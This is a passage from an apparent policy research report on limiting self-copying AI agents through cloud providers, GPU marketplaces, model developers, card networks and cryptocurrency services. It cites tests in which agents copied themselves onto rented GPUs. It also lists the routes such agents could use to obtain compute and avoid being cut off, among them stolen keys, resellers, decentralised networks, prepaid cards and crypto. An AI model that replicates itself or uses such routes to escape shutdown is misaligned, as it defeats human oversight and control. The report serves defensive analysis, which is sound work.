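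They wanted a threshold that would cover only the developers of the most advanced models and would change as technology did. They aimed to warn governments of sudden advances in AI and to close gaps in export controls, so they had no reason to include customers who rent a single GPU.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud providers. As securers, they would protect AI systems and infrastructure from theft and attack. As record keepers, they would store information about customers and their use of computing power. As verifiers, they would check what customers were doing, and as enforcers, they would restrict those who broke the rules. Enforcers' power to suspend accounts matters most against self-copying agents, but securing customers' machines also makes them harder to break into.

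Heim, Fist and colleagues argued that providers could do much of this without reading customers' data. Information that providers mostly already have can show how much computing a job has used and whether it is a large training run or inference, the everyday running of a finished model. This is not enough to detect a self-copying agent, because each copy is a small inference job and the provider needs to know whether that job is running an unauthorised agent.

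In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have gone further in one respect, by requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (rented servers, storage and similar resources) to verify the identity of their foreign customers, whatever the size of the account. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Arnold & Porter's *Dept. of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product* (2024) adds that the Secretary of Commerce could have exempted providers, or imposed bans and conditions on customers from certain countries.

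According to the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, the identity records were meant to help law enforcement get information about malicious users. Such records can lead investigators to the person behind an agent even if the provider noticed nothing wrong when it opened the account. They are less useful if the identity is stolen.

### The law in late 2026

Nearly three years later, Commerce appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the 2024 proposal. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the proposal to two executive orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 called for identity checks on foreign customers, and President Biden's order of October 2023 called for reports on AI training. The repeal of the Biden order in January 2025 removed part of the proposal's legal basis,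 but the 2021 order still supports the identity checks.

Congress has considered a different approach, which is to extend export controls to rented computing. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, had held that renting out cloud computing is not an export. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled technology and penalise violations. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and no Senate vote appears to have followed. A similar bill passed the House in 2024, but the Senate did not pass it.

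The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted before the Senate did. Its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, before the public had commented on it. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres have to investigate their customers, including who owns them indirectly.

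The rule controls the sale of the chips, so BIS did not need the new power over remote access that the House bill would grant. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says the rule narrows the old exception for cloud computing. The rule also applies to data centres outside the United States that use American technology. Another export rule, which the Federal Register (2026) published in January, allows some chip sales to China only if the buyer has rigorous KYC procedures to keep unauthorised users from using the chips remotely.

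India already has a broader rule. In April 2022 its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, directed data centres, cloud companies and providers of virtual private networks (VPNs) to record each customer's verified name, address and reason for renting, and to keep the records for at least five years. The rule applies however little computing power a customer rents. ExpressVPN and some other VPN companies responded by removing their servers from India, but kept selling to customers there. The EU's AI Act also regulates large models, but it places the duties on the companies that develop them, not on the cloud companies that rent out the machines.

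### Size thresholds and single GPUs

The American rules are based on computing power or the customer's nationality, neither of which is a good indicator of the danger from a self-copying agent. The October 2023 order provisionally set its reporting threshold at models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Running a finished model would not count toward that threshold, and one H100 GPU, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need roughly 3,200 years of training to reach it.

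The November 2026 rule sets a lower limit, but it is still far above what an agent needs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs, so 12 million TPP is about 760 GPUs.

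The rule adds up the computing power that a data centre, or a group of linked data centres, provides to all customers from the listed countries. An A100, which can run one copy of Qwen3.6-27B, has a TPP of about 5,000, so a data centre could host some 2,400 copies before reaching the limit, even if they all belonged to a Chinese company. A lineage that rents one GPU from each of many unconnected providers would stay below the limit at all of them. Copies belonging to an American customer would not count towards the limit anywhere.

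The identity checks in the 2024 proposal fit better because they had no minimum size. They would have applied to a foreign customer who rented one cheap server, but not to an American customer. An agent has no nationality, so the provider would have to rely on the nationality of whoever claims the account. A person in the United States, or a thief using an American's account, could therefore set up an agent without any check.

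A rule designed for self-copying agents would instead cover every customer who rents a GPU able to run a capable model. It would affect far more people, including students and small companies, which Egan and Heim's threshold was designed to avoid. The November rule may make such an extension somewhat cheaper, because data centres that serve foreign customers must now build systems to check them. But those systems are for checking who owns a company, which is a different task from checking large numbers of individuals.

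### Stolen accounts and resellers

Past cloud abuse is another reason not to rely on identity checks. The attackers in the Bedrock case used keys taken from a real customer, and InfoQ notes that thieves can resell this kind of access almost immediately. The buyer, which could be an agent, then uses the models under the victim's name and never deals with the provider.

Lawful resellers also separate the provider from the user. The 2021 executive order warned that foreign resellers make it easier for attackers to use American clouds without detection, and that attackers often move elsewhere before officials can obtain records about the infrastructure they used. The 2024 proposal therefore extended identity checks to foreign resellers. The check then depends on a foreign company that earns money from each customer it accepts. A provider could hold resellers responsible for abuse. It could also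 require them to pass on customers' identities, but they would resist giving their customer lists to a large competitor.

These routes let some agents get past a provider's checks, but the checks still help. An agent that has to buy a stolen account for each copy pays more than one that can sign up itself, and it loses the account when the owner notices the charges. Faster alerts would help owners notice sooner. For stolen accounts, the provider's monitoring therefore matters more than its sign-up checks. For resellers, someone has to check the final customer.

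### Cost, privacy and competition

Technology companies expect stricter identity checks to raise their costs and cause privacy problems, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Some of the cost is hard to avoid even if a rule covers only foreigners, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone, or at least asking them and deciding whom to believe. Providers already collect names and payment details for billing, but most of the work lies in verifying customers' identities.

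Identity checks also put customers' privacy at risk. A dissident who runs a website from a rented server may be in danger if a government obtains the provider's records, and a thief who steals identity documents can use them to pass checks elsewhere. A provider could reduce the risk by having an independent company verify customers and keep the documents, so that the provider stores only the result. Lawmakers could also limit the checks to customers who rent GPUs, since ordinary websites don't need them. But the checks would then miss agents without a language model, such as the seedbox programs, and agents that rent a cheap server and buy access to a model elsewhere.

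Stricter providers may also lose customers to rivals abroad, as India lost servers to other countries. Egan and Heim proposed persuading other governments to adopt the same scheme. Where persuasion fails, the US could apply pressure through the November rule, because BIS can attach conditions to American chips wherever they go. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips. In principle, the US could make customer checks a condition of every such licence. That would work only for future sales of chips that buyers cannot get elsewhere, and it would do little about the GPUs that thousands of smaller owners already have.

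## GPU rental markets and model access

If Amazon, Microsoft and Google all refuse an agent, it can still rent a GPU from many smaller sellers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) cites a mid-October price survey that found 34 providers advertising the H100. Even if the three largest clouds were among them, at least 31 other companies were offering the chip. These sellers differ in who has the power to refuse a customer.

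### Who can refuse a customer

Specialised GPU clouds own the machines they rent out, so a single company can refuse a customer or switch off a machine. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises prices from $0.43 an hour, with a one-hour minimum rental and a set-up time of about 90 seconds. With short rentals, an agent loses less when a seller shuts it down, and the seller can drop a suspicious customer without breaking a long contract.

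Marketplaces such as Vast.ai list machines that belong to other people and companies. The marketplace's operator runs the accounts and collects the payments, so it can ban a customer from every machine on the site. A machine's owner can withdraw it, but usually knows little about who is renting it. Some companies, such as RunPod, offer both "secure" machines in professional data centres and "community" machines from other owners.

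Decentralised networks try to do without an operator. On Akash, a customer posts a request, machine owners bid for it, and a public blockchain records the lease. Customers generally pay in cryptocurrency tokens. Each owner can decline to bid, and the companies that run the network's most popular websites can refuse to serve someone, but nobody can ban a customer from the whole network. Individual refusals achieve little when there are many owners. If 100 owners each independently refuse an agent with 95 percent probability, the chance that at least one accepts is still over 99 percent.

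Renting from a stranger is also risky for the agent, because whoever controls a machine can usually read what is on it, including the keys to any money the agent holds. Recent data-centre GPUs can encrypt their work to prevent this, but ordinary graphics cards lack this feature.

### Whether a marketplace is a hub

A marketplace is a hub for the machines it lists, because one ban cuts a customer off from all of them. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* collects prices from Vast.ai and RunPod once a day. On November 14, 2026, it counted 107 offers on Vast.ai for GPUs with at least 80 GB of memory, only 11 of them for H100s. It also counted 39 offers for the RTX 5090 and 30 for the RTX 3090, both gaming graphics cards. The number of GPUs was probably higher, since one offer can include several.

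However, the owners can list their machines elsewhere. Suppose a marketplace with 1,000 machines introduces strict checks, and a tenth of the owners also use a site with lax ones. Agents can still rent 100 of the machines. More owners may join the lax site if the checks drive away lawful customers, because an RTX 5090 rented out all month brings in about $480 before fees. Public price lists do not show how many owners use more than one site, so it is hard to estimate how far one marketplace's checks would limit agents' access.

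Financial markets already treat GPU time as interchangeable. In August 2026, the futures exchange operator CME Group (2026) announced contracts based on the rental prices of H100 and B200 GPUs, to launch on October 5 if regulators agreed. According to The Full FX's *CME to Launch Compute Futures*, each contract represents a month's rent, and a CME executive said the aim was to turn computing into a standardised commodity. If one seller's GPU is as good as another's, an agent that can pass the checks loses little by switching, so the substitution rate is likely to be high.

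Resale adds sellers that are harder to supervise. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers describe AI start-ups quietly renting out capacity they had reserved for themselves. Faisal (2026) reports in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* that one of these start-ups earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business. As with other resale, the cloud company may never learn who is using the machine.

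### The rent of one copy

Qwen3.6-27B, the model that completed the three-hop chain in the Palisade tests, has 27 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it needs about 54 GB of memory and fits on an 80 GB A100. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 14 GB and fits on a gaming card, but loses some quality. The table gives the cost of renting one GPU for 30 days (720 hours).

| GPU | Memory | Price per hour | Rent for 30 days |
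|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 24 GB | $0.20 | about $140 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | $0.67 | about $480 |
| A100 | 80 GB | $1.39 | about $1,000 |
| H100 | 80 GB | $2.74 | about $1,970 |

The prices for the two gaming cards are typical Vast.ai offers in November, and the A100 price is RunPod's lowest. All three come from overfeed.news. The H100 price comes from an index of completed rentals in October that EconoTimes reported. The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53, but the two figures come from different data. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which covers more than 35 providers, has shown an H100 for much less, at $0.158 an hour. Its list includes spot rentals, which the seller can take back at short notice, so an agent could not count on keeping one.

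A copy therefore has to earn about $1,000 a month to run the uncompressed model, or $140 to $480 to run a compressed one. Rent is only part of the cost. Qu and colleagues require expected revenue to cover the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and work wasted on failed attempts.

There is little evidence on whether agents can earn this much. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. At that rate, the agent would earn about $860 in 30 days, enough for either gaming card but not for the A100. They also cite a 2025 test in which the best agents completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects to a professional standard. Models have improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence of what agents could earn now.

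How fast a population of agents can grow depends on what each copy has left after paying its rent. Suppose a copy earns $1,500 a month and pays $1,000 to rent an A100. It saves $500 a month, so it can pay the first month's rent for a new copy after two months. If the rent rises to $1,400, it saves $100 a month and needs 14 months. If a supplier's checks added $400 to each copy's monthly costs, for example by making it replace its accounts repeatedly, they would slow growth just as much. Checks that agents can get past may therefore still be useful when profits are thin.

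*AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (中财网, 2026), a Chinese financial news report, shows that the index price for renting a B200, a newer GPU, rose 40 percent in three months, from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of tokens, the units in which companies sell the output of AI models, fell over the same year. An agent that rents a GPU and sells its model's output would therefore pay more for the GPU while earning less per token.

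### Agents that depend on a closed model

Some agents don't need a GPU because they can run on a cheap server, send requests to a closed model such as Claude or GPT through the developer's API, and act on the replies. If the developer closes the account, every copy that uses it stops working at once, however many servers the copies run on.

The developer can also see much more than a company that rents out GPUs. A cloud company can measure how busy a GPU is and how much data it sends, but the agent's plans and instructions pass through the developer's systems as text. The developer can search that text for requests about how to set up a copy of the agent. Many lawful customers also use AI to set up servers, so the developer would have to tell their requests apart from the agent's.

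An agent that runs open weights on its own GPU has no developer to cut it off. Other arrangements lie between these two:

| How the agent gets its model | Who can cut it off | What it needs to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Account with the developer of a closed model | The developer | A new account or another model |
| Reseller of closed models | The reseller, or the developer by closing the reseller's account | Another reseller |
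| Stolen access key | The key's owner or the developer | Another key |
| Company that hosts an open model | That company | Another company that hosts the same model |
| Open weights on a rented GPU | The company or person renting out the GPU | Another GPU |

Resellers offer many companies' models through a single account, and Qu and colleagues note that some accept cryptocurrency. A model's developer may see only the reseller's account, and closing that account would also cut off the reseller's lawful customers. The developer could instead require resellers to give each user a separate identifier, so that it can block users individually.

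A stolen key gives an agent access without an account of its own, as in the Bedrock theft, until someone notices and disables the key.

### What developers of closed models do

Developers have begun to check who their customers are. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that wanted API access to some of its most advanced models. Someone at the organisation has to show a government-issued identity document, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit matters for self-copying agents because a banned customer cannot keep opening new accounts with the same document.

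Developers also look for abuse after they sell access to their models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had caught a group using Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations, and that it believed the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. It spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. A self-copying agent could set up hundreds of copies in that time, which could be disastrous if each had its own model weights. Closing the accounts would still stop the copies if they all depended on those accounts.

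Bans are less effective when customers can replace their accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. One reselling network had run more than 20,000 such accounts at once, and new accounts replaced banned ones. People organised this without self-copying agents, but it shows that a determined buyer could keep large-scale access to a closed model even though the developer was watching for abuse.

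A developer that cuts off an agent's access to its model may weaken the agent without stopping it. The Claude agents in the Palisade tests installed Qwen models, and the best Claude agents left working copies far more often than the Qwen agents did. If Anthropic closed the account behind such an agent, the Qwen copies could carry on, but they would probably make fewer copies. This would lower R and might bring it below one. The effect will shrink if open models catch up.

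### The 2024 disagreement about paying for computing

Segerie argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (May 2024) that AI safety researchers were neglecting the danger of self-copying agents. Segerie thought much depended on whether an agent could steadily earn enough to rent a cloud GPU, which the post priced at $1 an hour. Commenters on the forums where the post appeared discussed whether anyone could prevent agents from buying computing power.

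One commenter thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing. The commenter also expected larger groups of agents to be easier to detect and shut down. Another replied that stopping agents from paying for computing would mean controlling who could buy or rent machines with eight H100s, which might be quite difficult. Others pointed to the many GPUs around the world that nobody tracks, and one had rented three eight-GPU machines the week before without any identity check.

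The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Those who doubted that anyone could shut down every agent accepted that governments and companies could limit the agents' numbers and keep them from most of the world's GPUs. Their opponents mostly argued that agents operating on the margins could not keep up with the leading AI companies, which could be true even if the agents were impossible to eliminate.

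Later hardware evidence favours those who expected sales controls to be difficult. In 2024, the commenter who proposed controlling eight-GPU machines imagined a model whose weights took up 5 terabytes even after compression, and which needed 8 to 12 of the machines. At $2.74 an hour for each H100, renting them would cost about $126,000 to $189,000 a month. In 2026, a model that can copy itself runs on one A100 for about $1,000 a month. A defender who watched only large machines would miss it, and watching every suitable GPU would mean including gaming cards. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model imagined in 2024 was far more powerful. An agent that powerful would still need a large monthly sum, and its purchases would be easier to notice.

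The claim that buyers face few identity checks also remains mostly true. American law still does not require cloud companies to verify every customer who rents a GPU. Some sellers may have become stricter since 2024, but an agent can rent GPUs as long as one seller has not.

Scarce chips could help the defender, because a seller with a waiting list loses nothing by turning a doubtful customer away. B200 rents rose over the autumn of 2026, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in the weeks before its publication. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports one explanation, given in December by Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out GPUs. He said that large clusters with fast connections are scarce, while clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that don't need such connections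 are getting cheaper. A copy that needs one GPU is in the cheaper part of the market. The 5-terabyte model is perhaps there too, since it would need 64 to 96 GPUs and might manage with an ordinary data-centre network. Sellers with idle machines have a reason to accept customers they would otherwise refuse.

Another commenter predicted that competition would help defenders. Companies that run AI agents under human control would sell the same services, lowering the price of the work and raising the price of computing until an independent agent could no longer make a profit. Changes in token prices and GPU rents in 2026 fit this prediction, although they may have other causes. Competition would have little effect on an agent that steals its computing power.

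Theft also weakens the distinction the more optimistic commenter relied on, between earning money and paying for computing, because an agent that steals a cloud account gets GPUs directly from the crime without paying. For agents that do pay, the argument depends on whether banks, card companies and cryptocurrency services can block payments more reliably than the many GPU sellers can refuse customers.

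## Banks and card processors: the evidence from spam

Around 2010, a large online trade in medicines, replica watches and counterfeit software advertised through spam and was paid mostly by credit card. The sellers could replace a blocked website within minutes, but only a few banks would process their card payments. Researchers measured how much the sellers depended on these banks, then tracked what happened when brand owners and card networks tried to cut off the payments. This research is the best evidence that a defender can stop an online business through its payments. However, it covers sellers, so it may not apply to an agent that rents a server, which is a buyer.

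### How a card payment reaches the seller

A card payment involves at least five parties. The buyer has a card from an issuing bank, the seller has an account with an acquiring bank, and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains the steps. The seller sends the card number and price to the acquiring bank, which asks the issuing bank for authorisation through the network. The issuing bank can consider the amount, the buyer's available money, the seller's bank and country, and a code for the seller's line of business. If it approves, it sets the money aside and transfers it later, often after about a day.

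Banks often leave the technical work to a processor. A payment service provider can also accept cards on behalf of many small sellers, through its own contract with an acquiring bank. Each of these companies can stop a payment:

| Party | How it can refuse |
|---|---|
| Seller | Rejects the order before asking for payment |
| Processor or payment service provider | Drops the seller |
| Acquiring bank | Declines to open the seller's account, or closes it |
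| Card network | Fines or expels a bank that breaks its rules |
| Issuing bank | Declines the purchase or cancels the card |

The acquiring bank has the most to lose from a bad seller, because buyers can dispute a charge months later and the bank bears the cost if the seller has disappeared. Many banks therefore refuse risky businesses such as online pharmacies. Companies that process payments for these businesses may charge 10 percent or more of each sale, compared with under 2 percent for an ordinary shop. They also commonly hold back 10 percent of the seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller with sales of $1 million a month would have $300,000 to $600,000 held back at any time, and could lose all of it after a criminal complaint.

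### From spam links to banks

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) followed the trade from the email to the bank. The researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and used automated browsers to visit the domains behind 98 percent of them. They identified 45 sales programmes by grouping similar pages. Each programme supplied website designs, took payments and arranged deliveries for many independent spammers, who earned a commission.

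They then tried to buy goods 120 times. Of these orders, 76 were authorised and 56 went through to final payment. The company that issued the researchers' cards could see where each payment request came from, so every authorised order revealed the seller's bank. Only 13 banks handled these orders.

Levchenko and colleagues compared the stages of the trade by calculating how much of the spam could no longer lead to a sale if the most heavily used companies at each stage refused to serve the sites.

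| Stage | Most used company | Alternatives | Cost or time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | NauNet, almost 40% | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 for a domain bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | Evolva Telecom, just over 10% | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked machines | From $30 a month |
| Card payments | Azerigazbank, over 60% | The few banks that knowingly accept such sellers | Days or weeks |

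Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods. This figure is weighted by spam volume rather than sales, so the banks' share of the money may have been different. It also assumes that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, which the test purchases confirmed with two exceptions.

The registrar NauNet also had a large share, but its customers could move to another registrar almost immediately. A new bank account required checks by the bank, the card network and usually a processor. Levchenko and colleagues found no middleman who would provide a working account in less than five days. A business also had to hold the account, although one middleman advertised shell companies ready for immediate use.

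The researchers kept buying for four months after the study. Many programmes kept the same bank, and most of those that switched moved to one the study had already found. Only one new bank appeared. This suggests that few banks were available, but hardly anyone was trying to close the accounts at that time.

### Complaints to the card networks

In 2011, Visa raised its fines and classified online pharmacies as high-risk, and brand owners began to use a faster complaint process. A brand owner bought a counterfeit product from a website and reported the site to the card network. The network then identified the acquiring bank and told it to deal with the seller or face penalties.

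McCoy and colleagues obtained data on about 170 of these complaints. They also tried to place 676 orders with 40 pharmacy and software programmes over two years, and 429 succeeded. In almost all cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows where the next successful order went after an account was no longer used.

| Next successful order | 185 accounts without complaints | 48 accounts with complaints |
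|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Another bank | 45% | 69% |
| None | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced sellers to change banks, which could cost them more than $1 million in held-back revenue. But the share of accounts with no successor was almost the same with or without complaints. If replacing an account counts as substitution, the substitution rate was about 0.8 in both groups. The true rate may have been higher, because some programmes had learned to recognise test buyers and refuse their orders.

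In November 2011, complaints named both accounts used by the pharmacy programme PharmCash, one at a bank in Mauritius and one at a bank in Georgia. Neither account was in use two months later. PharmCash opened a new account at each bank, lost both after further complaints, and moved to two banks in China.

Software sellers fared much worse than pharmacy sellers. From November 2011, one large software company complained about every counterfeit-software programme and pursued each new account they opened. Of the 16 software accounts that drew complaints, six were not replaced, compared with four of 32 pharmacy accounts. One programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it would close while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum announced the end of the trade, then wrote a week later that all such programmes had closed. A banking crisis had also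 hit one of the sellers' four main banks at about the same time, so the complaints may not have been the only cause.

McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts sporadically only raises sellers' costs, and that driving sellers out of business takes persistent pressure on every programme. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, later studied a different trade, services that attack websites for hire, and found that action against their payment accounts limited what the sellers could do and made accepting payments riskier for them.

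### Which sellers adapted

Two programmes that sold counterfeit software kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products while still selling counterfeits of other brands. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it, and the other owners had not joined the campaign. Some pharmacies similarly replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions.

Others tried to keep test buyers out by telephoning new customers or asking for identity documents, and one programme demanded a prescription. These checks made investigations more expensive, but they also drove away real customers. After one programme began to require photo identification, one of its spammers reported that only about 10 percent of orders were going through.

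Many pharmacies disguised their business. In 2010, nearly 90 percent of their payments carried the correct code for medicines, but by mid-2012 about 70 percent carried a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software programme took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. These disguises broke the card networks' rules regardless of the product, so a bank could close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

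Several programmes tried other payment methods, including PayPal, bank transfers and Bitcoin. For software sellers, at least, these seem to have failed because customers expected to pay by card. The sellers therefore depended on banks largely because of their customers' habits, which people who buy servers with cryptocurrency don't share.

### Agents as buyers

When an agent rents a server by card, the seller is usually a lawful cloud company. Closing that company's account with its acquiring bank would cut off all its other customers, so a defender has to act through the bank that issued the agent's card. That bank sees the seller's name and the amount, but not what runs on the server. A monthly payment of $1,000 for a GPU looks the same from a start-up or a self-copying agent. The bank can check who opens an account and act if the cloud company reports abuse, but it is unlikely to recognise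 an agent from its purchases.

Buyers can also replace a card much faster than sellers can replace an account. Levchenko and colleagues arranged with a card issuer to create a new prepaid card for every purchase. The issuer knew who they were, but the sellers saw a different card number each time. Blocking one number therefore achieves little if the issuer keeps serving the same customer.

Some pharmacies got around this by refusing every card from an issuer that test buyers had used, which forced McCoy and colleagues to work with several issuers. A GPU seller could likewise refuse every card from an issuer with weak identity checks. The seller would lose that issuer's lawful customers, but the issuer would have a reason to improve its checks.

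Levchenko and colleagues also suggested that American card-issuing banks refuse certain kinds of online payment to any bank on a blacklist, which investigators could update with a few test purchases faster than sellers could find new banks. American issuers already blocked some gambling payments in a similar way. This could work against a GPU seller that knowingly accepts agents, if it shares its bank with few lawful businesses. Used against an ordinary cloud company, it would block far too many lawful payments.

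The evidence from spam applies most directly to an agent's income. Like any seller, an agent that sells its work for card payments needs an account with an acquiring bank or a payment service provider. In the earlier example, a copy that earns $1,500 a month and pays $1,000 in rent can fund another copy in two months. If the provider treats it as a high-risk seller and holds back 10 percent of its revenue for 180 days, funding another copy takes three months. If the provider also charges a 10 percent fee, it takes five. If the provider closed the account, the agent would also lose the held-back money.

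However, the spam trade consisted of a few dozen large programmes that had to advertise to the public, so investigators could find them by clicking on links. A population of agents might instead be hundreds of small sellers doing lawful work such as writing or programming. Their customers would have no reason to complain, and no brand owner would pay for test purchases. Agents could also earn money through a freelance website or an account in someone else's name, in which case the defender would depend on the website's checks or on the account holder's bank.

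### Card payments by AI agents since 2025

Card networks have begun building systems for agents that pay on a person's behalf. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which requires agents to register and pass verification before they can make payments for users. In October, Visa (2025) introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which approved agents cryptographically sign their requests so that sellers can tell them from malicious bots.

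Mastercard and Google then introduced Verifiable Intent, a standard for recording what a buyer has authorised, in March 2026. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes the problem as knowing that an agent does what its user asked and nothing more. According to The Paypers, the standard confirms the buyer's approval of a purchase if the buyer is present. If the agent is acting alone, the standard gives the seller enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

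Some of the new products cover the purchases that a self-copying agent would need to make. In March, Visa (2026) published a specification for card payments by agents that buy computing power and cloud services. Mastercard's Agent Pay for Machines lets an agent make purchases once a business has approved a plan and a spending limit. In Mastercard's example, an agent buys web hosting for a coffee shop. Crossmint (2026) announced in June that holders of eligible American Visa cards could use them in agent systems such as OpenClaw and Claude Code.

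Visa's requirements for developers say that a company offering an agent must register its legal name and website, along with a tax number or similar business identifier, or details of its relationship with an acquiring bank. The cardholder must set up a passkey, a login credential tied to a device, and approve the agent's instructions. The requirements include no separate check of the cardholder's identity. A passkey shows that someone with access to the device gave approval, but not who that person is, so Visa leaves it to the bank that issued the card to verify the person. Prepaid cards are eligible, and issuers do not always verify the holders of low-value ones.

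A known company must therefore be responsible for the agent service, and a cardholder for the payment, but the network does not itself verify the cardholder. Registering the company also provides little information about an individual copy, because one company's service may have millions of users.

Shared rules for payments by AI agents are at an early stage. EMVCo, which writes technical standards for card payments, invited comments until September 30, 2026 on a draft framework for recording what a consumer has authorised an agent to do. It said it might later consider ways to identify the agent ("Know Your Agent"). Nobody has to adopt the framework yet (PYMNTS, *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*). Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments company Ant International on a shared know-your-agent protocol (Adams 2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in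 agentic commerce*).

An agent can avoid all these systems by entering a card number on an ordinary payment page, as a person would. Registration would hinder it only if server sellers could tell automated buyers from people and refused the unregistered ones.

Spending limits might help more, because they work even if nobody recognises the agent. At $1,000 a month for an A100, a monthly limit of $1,000 would allow only one copy at a time, provided the limit applied to the cardholder rather than to each copy. This would contain an agent that spread against its user's wishes. But a user who wanted it to spread could set a much higher limit, and then only the card's credit limit or balance would restrain it.

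## Cryptocurrency exchanges and stablecoin issuers

An agent that cannot get a bank account or a card can still hold cryptocurrency. A bank opens accounts only for people and companies it has identified, but whoever holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it. Software can create a key in a fraction of a second, and no bank has to approve the wallet or its payments. Qu and colleagues expect self-sovereign agents to rely on cryptocurrency because such agents have no legal identity to show a bank.

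Criminals chose Bitcoin for similar reasons. In a 2017 talk on ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, Google and its research partners noted that a Bitcoin wallet requires no identity card, that software can handle the payments automatically, and that nobody can reverse them. Irreversible payments also appeal to honest sellers, because a company that rents out a server for bitcoin does not risk a customer disputing a card charge months later.

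However, power companies and chip makers mostly want ordinary money, so someone usually has to convert the coins. An on-ramp changes ordinary money into cryptocurrency, and an off-ramp changes cryptocurrency back. Most of these services are exchanges, companies that hold their customers' money and coins and in most countries have to check their identities. Whether an agent needs an exchange depends on which currency it earns and which its supplier accepts.

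| The agent earns | The supplier accepts | Who converts the money | Identified companies between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary money | Cryptocurrency | The agent, through an on-ramp | A bank or payment service, and an exchange |
| Cryptocurrency | Ordinary money | The agent or a payment company, through an off-ramp | An exchange or payment company, and a bank |
| Cryptocurrency | Cryptocurrency | The supplier, later, through an off-ramp | None, unless the agent pays with a stablecoin |

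### Agents that have to convert their money

An agent that earns ordinary money needs an account with a bank, payment service or freelance website before it has anything to exchange. The exchange's identity check adds little if the same false identity passes both companies' checks. But an exchange's requirements can restrict who buys coins. Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues (2018), in *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end*, found that 34 percent of Cerber ransom payments came through two exchanges that accepted only Korean won and required a Korean phone number, so the buyers were probably in South Korea.

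If an agent earns coins and its supplier wants dollars, the agent can sell the coins on an exchange or use a company that takes coins and pays the supplier. Either way, an identified company handles the conversion and can refuse the agent or hold its coins. After a refusal, the agent can take its coins to another exchange. If the company holds the coins, the agent loses money that might have paid the first month's rent for another copy.

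### Agents that earn and spend cryptocurrency

An agent that earns coins and pays its supplier in coins never needs an exchange. Dogariu and Pouwelse designed their seedbox programs to work this way, by renting servers from a marketplace that takes Bitcoin. The supplier can still check its customers. If it does not, the next company that might intervene is the exchange where the supplier sells its coins to pay for power and hardware.

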